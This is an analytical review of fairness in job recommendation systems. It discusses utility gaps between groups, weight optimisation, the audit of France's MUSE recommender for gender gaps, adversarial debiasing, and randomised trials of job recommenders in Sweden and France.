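The lemma holds only if predictions are right for each combination of person and job, which is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose half of a group would click on job A with probability 0.5 and job B with probability 0.1, and the other half would do the opposite. A model that predicts 0.3 for everyone and both jobs is right on average, so it passes an ordinary calibration test, but its predictions don't show who prefers which job. The group ends up clicking 30% of the time. If another group has the same tastes but a model whose predictions reflect each member's preferences, that group clicks 50% of the time. Two groups with the same priorities can thus get unequal results from calibrated models because one model is more informative.

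Real predictions also contain random error, especially for rare actions. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, worked out the best weights for a user when a system compares two items using such noisy predictions. The best weight on an action is proportional to

(how much likelier the action is on the better item) / (variance of the prediction error)

Suppose a person is 20 percentage points more likely to apply to the better of two jobs, but only 10 points more likely to click on it. If the error variance is 0.04 for applications and 0.01 for clicks, dividing each difference by its variance gives 5 for applications and 10 for clicks. Clicks should therefore get twice the weight of applications, even though applications are more closely tied to what the person wants. When Milli and colleagues applied the method to about 70 million links shared on Facebook, weights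 that accounted for noise gave users more value than weights that did not.

This weakens the practical advice one might draw from the lemma. A small group usually supplies less training data, so predictions about its applications may be noisier. Ranking by the group's true priorities could then serve it worse than a ranking that gives clicks more weight.

### Three parts of the gap

Hsu and colleagues split the utility gap between groups into three parts. The best job in the whole catalogue may be worth more to one group than to the other, retrieval may miss more of one group's best jobs, and the ranking may rely on inaccurate estimates of one group's preferences. The researchers prove bounds for the last two parts.

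Adding a job 3 to the example, with a click probability of 0.3 and an application probability of 0.4, shows all three parts at once. It is worth 0.38 to the minority and 0.32 to the majority. Retrieval returns it for the majority, who still prefer job 1, but not for the minority.

| | Majority | Minority | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the best job in the catalogue | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
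| Lost because retrieval missed that job | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lost because the ranking used the wrong weights | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Utility received | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Suppose the platform repairs retrieval and leaves the weights alone. Job 3 now reaches the ranking stage for the minority, but the majority's weights give it a score of 0.32, below job 1's 0.42. The minority still sees job 1, so its utility stays at 0.18. Correcting only the weights raises it to 0.28, and correcting both raises it to 0.38. An engineer who tested only the retrieval repair would see no benefit, although the repair adds 0.10 once the weights are corrected.

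A ceiling on the loss from misjudged preferences follows from the serving rule. The job on the screen scored at least as high under the platform's weights as the job the group would have preferred, so

loss ≤ sum over actions of (group's weight − platform's weight) × (prediction for the preferred job − prediction for the job shown)

For jobs 1 and 2, this gives a ceiling of (−0.6 × −0.3) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.30, while the actual loss is 0.10. The ceiling is zero when the weights agree or when the two jobs have the same predictions. Misjudging a group's priorities therefore does serious harm only when the error is large and the available jobs force a choice between, say, many clicks and many applications.

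For retrieval, the smallest possible loss is more useful to know. Once retrieval has dropped job 3, the minority can get at most 0.28, so it loses at least 0.10 however good the ranking is. If retrieval drops the job for only 30% of the minority, the average loss is at least 0.03. The loss would be smaller if the catalogue held many near-equivalents of job 3, as it might for common occupations in a big city.

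### Whether checking single models still helps

Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019) agree in *Practical Compositional Fairness* that a system built from fair components may be unfair. But on several datasets, including one from a large working recommender, they achieved most of the fairness they wanted in the whole system by improving individual components alone.

The two papers measure different things. Wang and colleagues measured how much exposure groups of items received and how accurately the system ranked pairs of items, and neither measure involves users with different priorities. If a gap arises because one model predicts badly for some group, the obvious remedy is to repair that model. In the two-job example, both models are already accurate, so neither needs repair.

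Single-model tests remain in use. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) reports a test of a model that recommends items to members. The test used NDCG, a score that is higher when relevant items appear nearer the top of a list. All the groups' confidence intervals overlapped, so the test found no significant difference in quality. If the score covers only items that reached the ranking model, it can't detect good items that retrieval missed. The score also depends on how relevance is defined, and a group that cares more about applications than clicks may need a different definition.

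Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing FACTER*, cite Hsu and colleagues on the retrieval problem. They tried to reproduce FACTER, a method that adds instructions to a language model's prompt when its recommendations seem to depend on a user's gender, age or occupation. In one test, the model ranked a list of 40 films that was guaranteed to include the relevant ones. They point out that a real retrieval stage may miss relevant items, and that ranking cannot recover them.

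The same study gives an example of a component's fairness score improving without a similar improvement in its recommendations. FACTER counts a violation when a recommendation's score passes a threshold, and it loosens the threshold as violations occur. Using this changing threshold, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues counted about eight violations in the film-ranking test. Using the original threshold, they counted 60, compared with 61 for the same language model without fairness instructions.

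### Searching for better weights

If a platform can't rely on fair components, it can adjust the whole system and measure what each group gets. Hsu and colleagues do this with Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding good settings in few trials. This is useful for a job platform, where a trial might be a live experiment lasting a week or more. They first test a few sets of weights and fit a statistical model to the results. The model estimates how each untested set would perform and how uncertain that estimate is. They then test the most promising set, update the model and repeat.

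Their version, called fair-EHVI, pursues average utility and equality between groups together. Equality here comes from DER, which Hsu and colleagues reverse so that higher values mean more equal groups, although their text also describes it the other way round. (In the calculations below, DER keeps its usual direction, with 0 meaning equality.)

Usually no single setting is best for both utility and equality. The settings that no other setting beats on both counts form a frontier, and the method searches for trials that would push this frontier outwards. It measures progress by the area under the frontier on a chart of utility against equality.

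The two-job example shows how this works, using Hsu and colleagues' 80/20 split between majority and minority and measuring equality as 1 − DER. Showing everyone job 1 gives an average utility of 0.372 and equality of 0.84. Showing everyone job 2 gives 0.232 and 0.986. The area under these two points is 0.346. Showing each group the job it prefers would give 0.392 and 0.96 and increase the area to 0.382, so a search that predicted this result would test that option next.

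If the platform had to use one set of weights for everyone, a search for utility alone would instead choose job 1, because 0.372 is more than 0.232. It would keep choosing job 1 until the "minority" made up two-thirds of all users. The main argument for including equality in the search is that average utility mostly reflects what the largest group wants.

Hsu and colleagues compared their method with random search and with a search that optimized only utility, and they present it as effective on synthetic and real data. The comparison with random search tests whether the method finds good trade-offs in few trials, which matters to a company that has to run each trial on its users. Beating the utility-only search on equality is less impressive because that search ignores equality.

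The method would be much harder to use with hires. A single comparison of hire rates can require hundreds of thousands of people per group and months of waiting, and a search needs results for many sets of weights. Using predicted hires would be faster, but errors in the predictions would affect the search.

### What equal utility rewards

Friedberg and colleagues meant DER to prompt a closer look at an experiment. They warned that a departure from parity isn't necessarily unfair, because groups may want different things. A search that uses DER as its target will select whatever lowers it, whether or not the results are fairer.

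| What the platform shows | Majority utility | Minority utility | Average utility | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 to everyone | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.372 | 0.16 |
| Each group's preferred job | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.392 | 0.04 |
| Job 2 to everyone | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.232 | 0.014 |
| Each group's less preferred job | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.212 | 0.01 |
| Job 2 to a random 80% of each group, job 1 to the rest | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.260 | 0 |

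Giving each group the job it likes less produces a better DER than giving each group the job it likes more. Including utility in the search rules out that choice, because the last row has both higher utility and a better DER. But although the last row has a perfect DER, it is worse for both groups than the second row. Both rows could lie on the frontier, and the search gives no basis for preferring one, so someone at the company has to choose.

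Part of the problem is that the two groups' utilities are on different scales. The minority's best available job is worth 0.28 and the majority's is worth 0.42, mostly because the minority cares about applications, which are less common than clicks. DER counts this gap as inequality even when each group sees its best job. One solution is to divide each group's utility by the most it could get. Showing everyone job 1 then gives the majority 100% of its best result and the minority 64%, while showing each group its best job gives both 100%.

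Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) use a similar correction in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*. They divide the exposure a ranking gives to jobs a person is interested in by the exposure an ideal ranking would give those jobs. They also found that an average across all jobs can hide gaps between men and women. They simulated a job platform with 8,000 users and 300 vacancies, classed as managerial, administrative or other. Men and women had the same interests, but the training data left out some of women's interest in managerial jobs and some of men's interest in administrative jobs. The resulting rankings served women worse on managerial jobs and men worse on administrative ones. These gaps cancelled out, so average utility was about equal for men and women however much data was missing.

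DER calculated on average utility would miss this too. If women get an average utility of 0.25 from administrative jobs and 0.10 from managerial ones, while men get the reverse, both groups total 0.35 and DER is zero, even though the recommender is steering women away from management.

Taturyan and colleagues removed the hidden gaps by requiring equality within each category. With the rankings they had available, the only way to do this was to move towards showing jobs at random, which made results worse for both men and women. They then set a minimum utility for each category. When they required at least 90% of the original utility, the method kept a single existing ranking and the gaps stayed. With lower minimums, the largest gap shrank faster than utility fell. Setting a minimum lets a platform rule out equality that comes from making everyone's results much worse, though the trade-off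 remains.

They also tested film recommendations. An earlier fairness method levelled down, closing the gap between men and women in romance films by halving the utility women got from that genre. The new method, with its minimum set at 90%, narrowed the gap in every genre and changed each genre's utility by less than 10%.

Showing each group its preferred job requires different weights for different groups, which discrimination law may restrict. A platform could instead learn weights for each person without using gender or ethnicity. It would need evidence of what each person values, which their clicks and applications may not provide. Estimates for one person would also be noisier than those for a group.

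### From utility to hires

Hsu and colleagues start with the confirmed hire rate as the goal, but their experiments don't measure hiring. They used film ratings from MovieLens, data from the clothing retailer ModCloth, a dataset on electronics, and synthetic data, and they simulated the differences in preferences between groups. The experiments can therefore show that the search works when groups have known, different priorities. They provide no evidence on how much such priorities differ among job seekers or how much of any real gap those differences explain. Jobs also differ from films and clothes because an employer has to accept the applicant.

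The link from utility to hiring is an assumption, and it can fail even in the two-job example. Suppose at first that employers hire 5% of applicants for each job, regardless of group.

| | Majority utility | Minority utility | Majority hires per 1,000 people shown a job | Minority hires per 1,000 people shown a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees job 1 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 5 | 5 |
| Each group sees its preferred job | 0.42 | 0.28 | 5 | 15 |
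| Same, but job 2's employer hires only 1% of minority applicants | 0.42 | 0.28 | 5 | 3 |

When everyone sees job 1, utility is very unequal, but hire rates are the same. The framework's remedy gives the minority three times as many hires as the majority, while measured utility is still higher for the majority. In the last row, where the employer of job 2 discriminates, the remedy lowers the minority's hires from five to three, but utility and DER don't change.

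Adding hires to the list of predicted actions wouldn't necessarily solve this. The formal model assumes that group membership makes no further difference to the outcome once a person's features and the job are known. That assumption fails when an employer rejects women whom it would have hired as men. Suppose job 2's employer hires 5% of majority applicants and 1% of minority applicants, and the training data have the same 80/20 split and equal application rates. A model that ignores group would give every applicant a 4.2% chance of being hired. For every 1,000 minority members shown the job, it would predict 12.6 hires instead of the true three.

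A conventional check on a single model, comparing predicted with actual hires in each group, would expose the error here if the platform had enough reliable hire records. A system-level measure built from clicks and applications would miss it.

The weighted sum is also a questionable way to value a job. Bied and colleagues derive the value of coming across a vacancy from a model of job search:

value = p × σ × log(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

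Here p is the chance that an application succeeds, σ measures how much personal tastes vary, and Δ is how far the job exceeds the minimum that would make applying worthwhile. The probability of applying depends on Δ and σ. Two vacancies with the same Δ therefore attract applications at the same rate, but if p is 5% for one and 1% for the other, the first is worth five times as much to the job seeker. Changing the weight on applications can't separate them, because their application probabilities are identical. The formula multiplies by the chance of success, whereas a weighted sum adds its terms and can therefore give a job a high score for clicks alone, even if the person has no chance of getting it.

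This objection may matter less in practice. In their French trials, Bied and colleagues estimated that ranking jobs by predicted applications came fairly close to the best ranking under their model, probably because people already consider their chances of being hired when they decide where to apply. But those estimates are for job seekers' overall welfare, and a small average loss could still fall mainly on one group.

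The framework also models one person and one session at a time, so it leaves out competition. If job 1 has a single opening and the site shows it to 10,000 people, about 1,000 apply and one gets the job. The hire rate is then 0.1 per 1,000 people instead of five. Showing the two groups different jobs could fill two openings instead of one, but the utility formula doesn't count that benefit. It also leaves out the effect of rejection, which may make an applicant less willing to apply for similar jobs.

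## The French public employment service: a recommender trained on hires

A French team trained a recommender on the hiring records of Pôle emploi, the national employment agency now called France Travail. *Toward Job Recommendation for All* (Bied, Nathan and colleagues) describes the system, MUSE. *Fairness in job recommendations* (Bied, Gaillac and colleagues, 2023) audits it for gaps between women and men. The agency was not using the audited system, so the audit compares the jobs MUSE would have recommended with the jobs people applied for and got.

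The data cover 1.2 million job seekers, 2.2 million job ads and 285,992 hires in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region between 2019 and mid-2022. The team trained MUSE on 85% of the weeks and kept the other weeks, with 44,277 hires, for testing. They gave the model each job seeker's search criteria, qualifications, work history, CV text and number of children, but withheld gender.

### How MUSE learns from hires

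MUSE works in two stages, like LinkedIn's pipeline. The first stage reduces each job seeker and each ad to a list of numbers, with separate parts for skills, location and everything else, and scores a pair by how well the two lists align. During training, it compares the ad that led to a hire with a random ad from the same week, and adjusts until the first scores higher by a set margin. With all three parts, this stage placed 54% of hires among its top 100 ads, compared with 40% without the location part.

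The first stage selects 1,000 ads per person. In the test weeks, the job the person got was among them 82% of the time. The second stage re-ranks the 1,000 using more detailed information, such as the distance from home to workplace. Its training examples pair each hire with other ads from the same person's 1,000, so it learns to distinguish the job someone got from plausible alternatives.

The team chose hires as labels because a hire shows strong interest from both the job seeker and the recruiter. But hires are scarce, and 96% of the people who found work had only one in the data. Bied and colleagues also built a version that learned from 1.29 million applications, which improved its predictions of hires. It placed 40.2% of hires in its top 20 recommendations, compared with 38.0% for the version that used hires alone.

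The agency's records are better than LinkedIn's confirmed hires because caseworkers enter the hires, so the records don't depend on people updating a profile. In their 2026 paper on the French trials, Bied and colleagues warn that the records may miss hires made outside the agency, and they fill some gaps with employers' official declarations of new staff.

MUSE's score combines the chance that a person applies for a job with the chance that they get it if they apply. This is because most ads that didn't lead to a hire are ads the person never applied to. A high score therefore means that people with a similar profile tended to end up in similar jobs. Even with a complete record of hires, the score would not be the chance that an employer says yes.

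### Recall for women and men

The audit measures accuracy by recall at k, the share of hires for which MUSE ranked the job the person got among its top k recommendations. At 20 recommendations, recall was 36.6% for women and 33.3% for men. It was higher for women at every list length tested, from the top recommendation alone (5.8% against 5.3%) to the top 100 (60.3% against 57.6%). Bied and colleagues suggest that women give more weight to a short commute, which makes their choices easier to predict.

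Men are the disadvantaged group when measured by recall, with an impact ratio of 0.91. But recall here includes only people who found a job, so it could rise for women if employers rejected every woman except those with the most predictable careers.

Recall also counts a prediction as correct if the person took the job, whether or not they wanted it. The audit scored each top recommendation by the share of the person's five criteria (location, occupation, wage, contract and hours) that it met. Women's recommendations scored 0.028 lower than men's, or about one extra unmet criterion for every seven women. This is consistent with women's higher recall if women more often settle for jobs that don't meet their criteria, because a model trained on hires learns to recommend such jobs to them.

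### Comparing women and men with similar criteria

The team looked at the top recommendation for each of the 358,682 people registered in one week of 2022. The jobs recommended to women paid 2.3% less than those recommended to men and offered 2.9 fewer hours a week. Women were also 41 percentage points less likely to get a top recommendation in a male-dominated occupation, where women are under 20% of the people searching.

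Some of this reflects what people asked for. To separate that part, the audit uses double machine learning, which estimates the gap between women and men who have similar search criteria and qualifications. It fits the equation

Y − m(Z) = τ × (G − p(Z)) + error

Y is a feature of the recommended job, such as its wage. G is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and Z holds the criteria and qualifications. One model, m, uses Z to predict Y, and another, p, uses Z to predict the probability that the person is a woman. The method subtracts these predictions from Y and G, then regresses the first difference on the second. The slope, τ, is the gap between women and men that remains after accounting for Z. To avoid overfitting, each person's predictions come from models trained only on other people.

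Suppose seven women and three men want shop work, and three women and seven men want technical work. MUSE recommends shop jobs at €11.90 an hour to the women and €12.00 to the men, and technical jobs at €15.90 to the women and €16.00 to the men. The recommended wage averages €13.10 for women and €14.80 for men, a gap of €1.70. For the shop workers, m is €11.93 and p is 0.7, so each woman has a leftover wage of −€0.03 and a leftover gender of 0.3, while each man has €0.07 and −0.7. Fitting the slope over all 20 people gives −€0.10, which is the gap within each kind of work. The other €1.60 arises because more of the men wanted technical work, which pays more.

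Job seekers rarely match exactly on 110 target occupations and dozens of other criteria, so the team used random forests, a flexible prediction method, to estimate m and p. The team also needed men and women with comparable criteria, so it excluded anyone whose criteria made them more than 95% likely to be a woman or to be a man. This removed 35% of job seekers.

| Women minus men, top recommendation | Everyone | Comparable people | Comparable people, after controls |
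|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | −2.3% | −1.6% | −0.4% |
| Hours per week | −2.9 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Male-dominated occupation | −41 points | −22 points | −3.3 points |
| Permanent contract | −4.0 points | −3.4 points | −1.4 points |
| Executive position | −0.4 points | −0.9 points | −0.2 points |
| Distance from home | −0.47 km | −0.23 km | +0.40 km |
| Fit to criteria (0 to 1) | −0.028 | −0.019 | −0.011 |

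All the remaining gaps are statistically significant, but most are small. The gap in distance reverses, so women get recommendations for jobs slightly farther from home than men with similar criteria do.

The sizes of the gaps are less certain than the table suggests. Bied and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other prediction methods and called the results consistent. The signs stayed the same, but with XGBoost, another standard method, the remaining wage gap was 1.0% instead of 0.4%, and the gap in male-dominated occupations was 11 points instead of 3.3. The audit also reports that 17% of the wage gap is unexplained, which is the 0.4% gap for comparable people divided by the 2.3% gap for everyone. Among comparable people alone, the unexplained share is 25%, or about 60% using the XGBoost estimate.

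A harder problem is that the controls include the lowest wage a person would accept. If women ask for less because they expect employers to offer them less, the method counts the resulting gap as explained. The method also leaves out the 35% of job seekers whose criteria most clearly reveal their gender, so the estimates don't cover the most segregated parts of the job market.

### Recommendations against hires and applications

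To find out whether MUSE made existing inequality worse, the team calculated the same gaps for the jobs people got and the jobs they applied for. The next table shows these gaps after controls. Within each comparison, the gaps are for the same people, all of whom found work in the test weeks. The comparison with applications includes only the 12,515 people for whom the agency had recorded any.

| Women minus men, after controls | Jobs people got | MUSE's top recommendation | Jobs people applied for | MUSE's top recommendation |
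|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | −1.0% | −0.5% | −1.2% | −1.1% |
| Hours per week | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Male-dominated occupation | −14.1 points | −5.8 points | −14.2 points | −6.7 points |
| Permanent contract | −3.4 points | −2.7 points | −2.3 points | −2.1 points |
| Distance from home | −1.7 km | +0.5 km | −4.3 km | +0.5 km |
| Fit to criteria (0 to 1) | −0.019 | −0.022 | −0.029 | −0.025 |

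MUSE's gaps in wages, contracts and fit were statistically indistinguishable from those in hires and in applications. Its gaps in male-dominated occupations and working hours were clearly smaller. Bied and colleagues found no evidence that the system increases existing inequality.

The comparison with applications matters because people apply before an employer chooses among them. If MUSE had learned recruiters' prejudices, its gaps might look more like those in hires than those in applications. They don't, but the gaps in hires and applications are so similar that this is a weak test.

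The audit's discussion of applications omits distance, which is an exception. Women applied for jobs 4.3 km nearer home than comparable men did, while MUSE recommended jobs 0.5 km farther away, and the difference is statistically significant. If women apply nearby because they need a short commute, MUSE meets that need less well than their own searches do.

### Why past hires are a poor standard of fairness

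MUSE's gaps are no larger than those in past hires, but those hires may themselves have been unfair. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men see a vacancy for a warehouse supervisor, and the employer hires ten men and five women. Perhaps 100 men and 50 women applied, and the employer hired a tenth of each group. Or perhaps 100 of each applied, and the employer preferred men. MUSE learns only from the hires, so it would learn the same pattern in both cases.

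Applications would distinguish these two cases, but people apply less when they expect to be rejected, so applications don't measure only what people want. According to the audit, these expectations can also be wrong, so a woman may not apply even to an employer who would have treated her fairly. The sample also contains only people who found work. It therefore leaves out anyone whom every employer rejected, although their applications could be the best evidence of discrimination.

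A recommender can also widen a gap by copying it, because employers still make their own choices afterwards. In the earlier example, 100 women and 100 men applied, and the employer hired five women and ten men. A recommender that copied this two-to-one ratio might show the next such vacancy to 1,000 men and 500 women. If people and employers behave as before, 50 women apply and on average 2.5 get the job, compared with ten men. The impact ratio per registered person falls from 0.5 to 0.25. MUSE's smaller gap in male-dominated occupations reduces this danger, but only a trial that tracks employment could measure the net effect.

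Equal hiring totals wouldn't settle the question either, because they can hide differences between sectors. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of another public employment agency, found that women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those who got jobs, a difference that was not statistically significant. But in real estate and architecture, women's share fell from 27.0% of matched candidates to 14.6% of the shortlist. In healthcare, where women were already 70.7% of matched candidates, their share rose by 4.9 points. Women's share fell significantly in three other sectors and did not change significantly in 15. A recommender trained on hires from such a process could learn to recommend fewer real estate and architecture jobs to women.

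### Making the model ignore gender

Withholding gender from MUSE did not keep it out of the recommendations, because the other inputs reveal it. The team therefore tried adversarial debiasing. A second neural network, the adversary, tries to guess each person's gender from MUSE's internal description of the person and the job. MUSE then trains to minimise

prediction error − λ × adversary's error

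so it does better when it predicts hires well and the adversary guesses badly. The weight λ sets how much the second aim counts. The table shows the results for people who found work, with gaps before controls.

| λ | Recall at 20, everyone | Women | Men | Gap in male-dominated occupations | Gap in weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 35.1% | 36.6% | 33.3% | −23.6 points | −1.94 |
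| 0.001 | 34.6% | 36.0% | 33.0% | −4.5 points | −0.35 |
| 0.01 | 34.6% | 36.1% | 32.9% | −4.4 points | −0.34 |
| 0.1 | 34.2% | 35.6% | 32.7% | −4.5 points | −0.32 |
| 1 | 33.5% | 34.8% | 32.0% | −4.7 points | −0.31 |

At the highest weight, recall fell from 0.351 to 0.335. It fell by 1.8 points for women and 1.3 points for men, but remained higher for women. The wage gap shrank from 1.2% to 0.1%, and the gap in fit shrank from 0.028 to 0.004.

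Almost all of the improvement came at the lowest weight, which reduced recall by half a point. Raising λ a thousandfold reduced recall by another 1.1 points and barely changed the gaps, although the adversary's accuracy fell from 85% to 53%, close to guessing. An agency that cared about the recommendations themselves would have little reason to use a higher weight.

The harm from the lost recall is hard to judge. Suppose a woman took a job as a part-time cashier, but a nearby shop would have hired her as a supervisor. A recommender that ranks the supervisor job first and drops the cashier job from its top 20 loses recall, even though it serves her better. But if she wanted part-time work, the same change makes her recommendations worse. The adversary can't distinguish these cases because it penalises any trace of gender, including traces from job seekers' stated criteria. Bied and colleagues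 leave a more selective version to later work.

The audit doesn't report the average fit for women or for men, so the gap in fit may have shrunk only because fit got worse for the better-matched group. The team debiased only the second stage, so debiasing could not bring back suitable vacancies that the first stage had already dropped.

### Judging recommendations by salary

*Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (Rus, Luppes and colleagues, 2022) used a similar adversarial method but judged fairness by the salary of the recommended job. The researchers had about 900,000 résumés and 12 million vacancy texts from DPG Recruitment, and inferred gender from first names. To compare salaries, they matched each of 10,000 résumés to the vacancy with the most similar text among 23,501 that had salary information.

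Women's matches paid an average of €25.28 an hour and men's paid €26.09, a gap of €0.81 (3.1%). Replacing gendered words such as "she" and "he" with neutral ones widened the gap to €0.95. After adversarial debiasing, the averages rose to €27.06 for women and €27.15 for men, and the remaining gap of €0.09 was not statistically significant.

However, the matches may have become less suitable. Rus and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could identify the industries each person had expressed interest in. It found 37% of them using the original data and 21% using the debiased data. For legal work, the figure fell from 45% to 9%. Recommending a better-paid job does little for someone the employer won't hire, and recommending vacancies at random would also pass a test of equal average salaries.

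The gap also reversed in some types of job, which the average doesn't show. In automation and internet jobs, it went from €0.24 in men's favour to €1.50 in women's favour. In education and research, it went from €1.39 in women's favour to €1.41 in men's favour.

MUSE's original recommendations would fail this salary test because of their 2.3% wage gap, while the French audit treats the part of the gap explained by search criteria as potentially justified. A benchmark based on past hires may include discrimination, which the salary test avoids, but advertised salaries don't show whether the person could get the job. Rus and colleagues had no data on hires, so their finding that debiasing closes the wage gap applies to recommendations, not to actual pay.

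### Later work by the French team

The team has continued to develop its recommenders under the name Vadore. The 2026 paper by Bied and colleagues reports trials of several versions but leaves fairness to future research. It lists sex, age and children among the inputs to the machine-learning systems. The audited model did not receive sex as an input, so the gaps from 2023 may not hold for the newer versions.

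*Testing Recommender System with jobseekers in France* (Nathan, 2025) is the registration for a larger trial of the recommender that ranks jobs by the likelihood of a hire. According to the project's website, Vadore's *Using Data to Improve Job Search*, that trial is under way and the team plans others to test fairness adjustments. J-PAL's *Recommender System in the Labor-Market* describes a separate randomised evaluation in which the system helps caseworkers find candidates for employers' vacancies. The evaluation's planned outcomes include recruitment and fairness.

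## Randomised trials in Sweden and France: from clicks to jobs

The audit of MUSE couldn't show whether its recommendations would have got anyone hired. That requires a randomised trial that tracks employment among both people who saw recommendations and people who didn't.

A trial also separates the gap a recommender causes from the gap that existed before:

gap with recommendations = gap without them + (effect on women − effect on men)

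In the French trial described below, about 14% of women and 17% of men who received no recommendations found a short-term job within four months. Among people who received them, the figures were about 14.3% and 17.0%. On these estimates, the recommender narrowed the gap between women and men by about 0.3 percentage points, to 2.7. An auditor with data only on recipients would see the remaining gap and might blame the recommender for it.

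### How the Swedish system turned clicks into recommendations

In a preliminary paper, *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) tested a recommender on Platsbanken, the country's largest job board, run by the Swedish public employment service. The recommender learned only from clicks because, under the usual reading of European data-protection law, the agency could not use employment records or demographic data in its daily operations.

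Every day, the system used the previous 30 days of clicks to give each job seeker i and vacancy j a list of 128 numbers, xᵢ and yⱼ, similar to the lists in MUSE's first stage. It chose the numbers to minimise

Σ C(i, j) × (P(i, j) − xᵢ · yⱼ)² + a penalty for large numbers

P is 1 if the person clicked on the vacancy and 0 if not. C is a weight that grows with the number of clicks and is low for pairs without a click, since the person may never have seen the advertisement. People who clicked on the same vacancies end up with similar numbers, so the system recommends vacancies that others with similar tastes have viewed.

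Each person's list held up to ten vacancies. The team left out the most popular 15% or so, those with more than 200 clicks, to avoid sending everyone to the same employers. People who had clicked on fewer than three vacancies in the past 30 days got no list and were not part of the trial, so its results don't cover job seekers who rarely use the site.

Between April 2021 and March 2022, the team randomly assigned 1.9 million users to see recommendations or not. They also randomly selected about half of 605,000 vacancies to be eligible for display. A recommendation appeared only when a user assigned to see recommendations had an eligible vacancy on their list. The team could track employment for 245,566 people who had registered with the agency at some point since 2019.

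### A large effect on clicks and a small one on jobs

| Outcome | Without recommendations | With recommendations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily clicks on displayed recommendations | 0.116 | 0.168 | +45% |
| Daily clicks on all jobs | 3.775 | 3.790 | +0.4% |
| Daily applications to displayed recommendations | 0.017 | 0.022 | +31% |
| Daily applications to all jobs | 0.483 | 0.479 | −0.8% (not significant) |
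| Had any earnings afterwards | 60.6% | 61.0% | +0.7% |

The 45% rise in clicks and the 0.7% rise in employment aren't directly comparable, because the first counts only clicks on recommended jobs. About 70% of those extra clicks replaced clicks on other jobs. Across all jobs, clicks rose by only 0.4%, less than employment did. The employment effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.8 percentage points. Total applications didn't rise, so if the gain in employment is real, it probably came from better-aimed applications.

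Le Barbanchon and colleagues measured every step on the same 59 million pairs of a registered job seeker and a vacancy on that person's list, whether or not the vacancy appeared on screen. Displaying the vacancy raised clicks on it by 39%. It raised applications by 31%, although the paper gives two baseline application rates for these pairs, and the higher one implies a rise of about 23%. The chance that the person applied and then worked for that employer rose by 11% (95% interval 6% to 15%), a little over a quarter of the rise in clicks. An undated abstract of another version, *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, reports a hiring effect of 5% and an overall rise in employment of 0.6%.

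The effect shrinks partly because the extra applications were less successful. About 1.6% of the additional applications prompted by the recommendations led to a job, compared with about 4.5% of applications to these vacancies among people who saw no recommendations.

Some of the remaining effect is people taking one job instead of another. The next table shows hires per 100,000 pairs.

| | Vacancy eligible for display | Vacancy never displayed |
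|---|---|---|
| Job seeker sees recommendations | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| Job seeker sees none | 45.7 | 46.4 |

People who saw recommendations got more of the displayed jobs and fewer of the hidden ones. The pair-level effect of 10% or 11% includes both changes, because it comes from comparing the difference in the top row (4.0) with the difference in the bottom row (−0.7). Adding up each row gives 94.0 hires against 92.1, a net gain of 2%. The paper reports a p-value of 0.049 for this gain, which matches a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.10, so the evidence for a net gain in these jobs is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

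### Which groups gained in Sweden

In the Swedish trial, effects did not differ significantly between women and men. Effects on hiring were larger for people who had left school without a diploma and for those unemployed when they entered the trial, at about 20% for each group. Le Barbanchon and colleagues also list young people among those who gained most, but describe the differences by age as slight, and the difference in earnings effects was not statistically significant. About 45% of the registered sample was not Swedish, yet the paper's main group comparisons leave out origin.

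All these group effects concern hires at recommended employers. An unemployed person who took a recommended job might otherwise have found a different one, so a 20% rise in these hires could mean a much smaller rise in employment, or none.

The trial was too small to compare effects on employment between groups. The standard error of its overall effect was about 0.2 percentage points. If the sample is split into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice as large, about 0.4 points. The difference would have to be 1.1 points, nearly three times the average effect, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If women gained 0.6 points and men 0.2, a trial would need about 1.9 million people with linked employment records to detect the difference.

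The pair data are more precise but still do not rule out a sizeable difference between women and men. If hires had risen by 15% for one sex and 7% for the other, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant.

### Emails about firms likely to hire

The French trial recommended firms instead of vacancies. The public employment service runs a website called La Bonne Boîte ("the right firm"), which uses administrative data to predict how many people each firm will hire in each occupation, whether or not the firm has advertised. In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) report on the trial, in which the service emailed job seekers about specific firms.

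The team randomly chose two-thirds of the job seekers in 94 commuting zones to receive two or four emails, each naming up to two firms. The emails went out in November and December 2019. The analysis covers 800,297 people who were still looking for work when the emails started, and follows them for four months, until the first Covid lockdown.

The team also randomised firms, drawing 38,810 of the 98,366 on the site to recommend and giving some of them about twice as many recommendations as others. They used a model of the local labour market to set the probability of recommending each firm to each person, with the goal of maximising total hires. The probability was higher for firms with more predicted hires and lower for firms hiring in distant occupations. In the model, a firm that receives more applications accepts a smaller share of them. Because the team knew every probability, they could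 compare recommended pairs of person and firm with similar pairs that the draw had left out.

A quarter of recipients clicked on a link. The share who found any job rose by 0.08 percentage points from 19%, which was not significant. The share who found a short-term contract rose by 0.14 points from 15% (p = 0.09), and this effect differed between groups. The share who found a long-term contract did not change significantly.

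| Group | Found a short-term job without emails | Effect, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | +0.29 | 0.11 |
| Men | 17% | −0.04 | 0.13 |
| High school diploma | 16% | +0.28 | 0.11 |
| No diploma | 15% | −0.08 | 0.13 |
| Under 38 | 19% | +0.15 | 0.13 |
| 38 and over | 12% | +0.16 | 0.11 |
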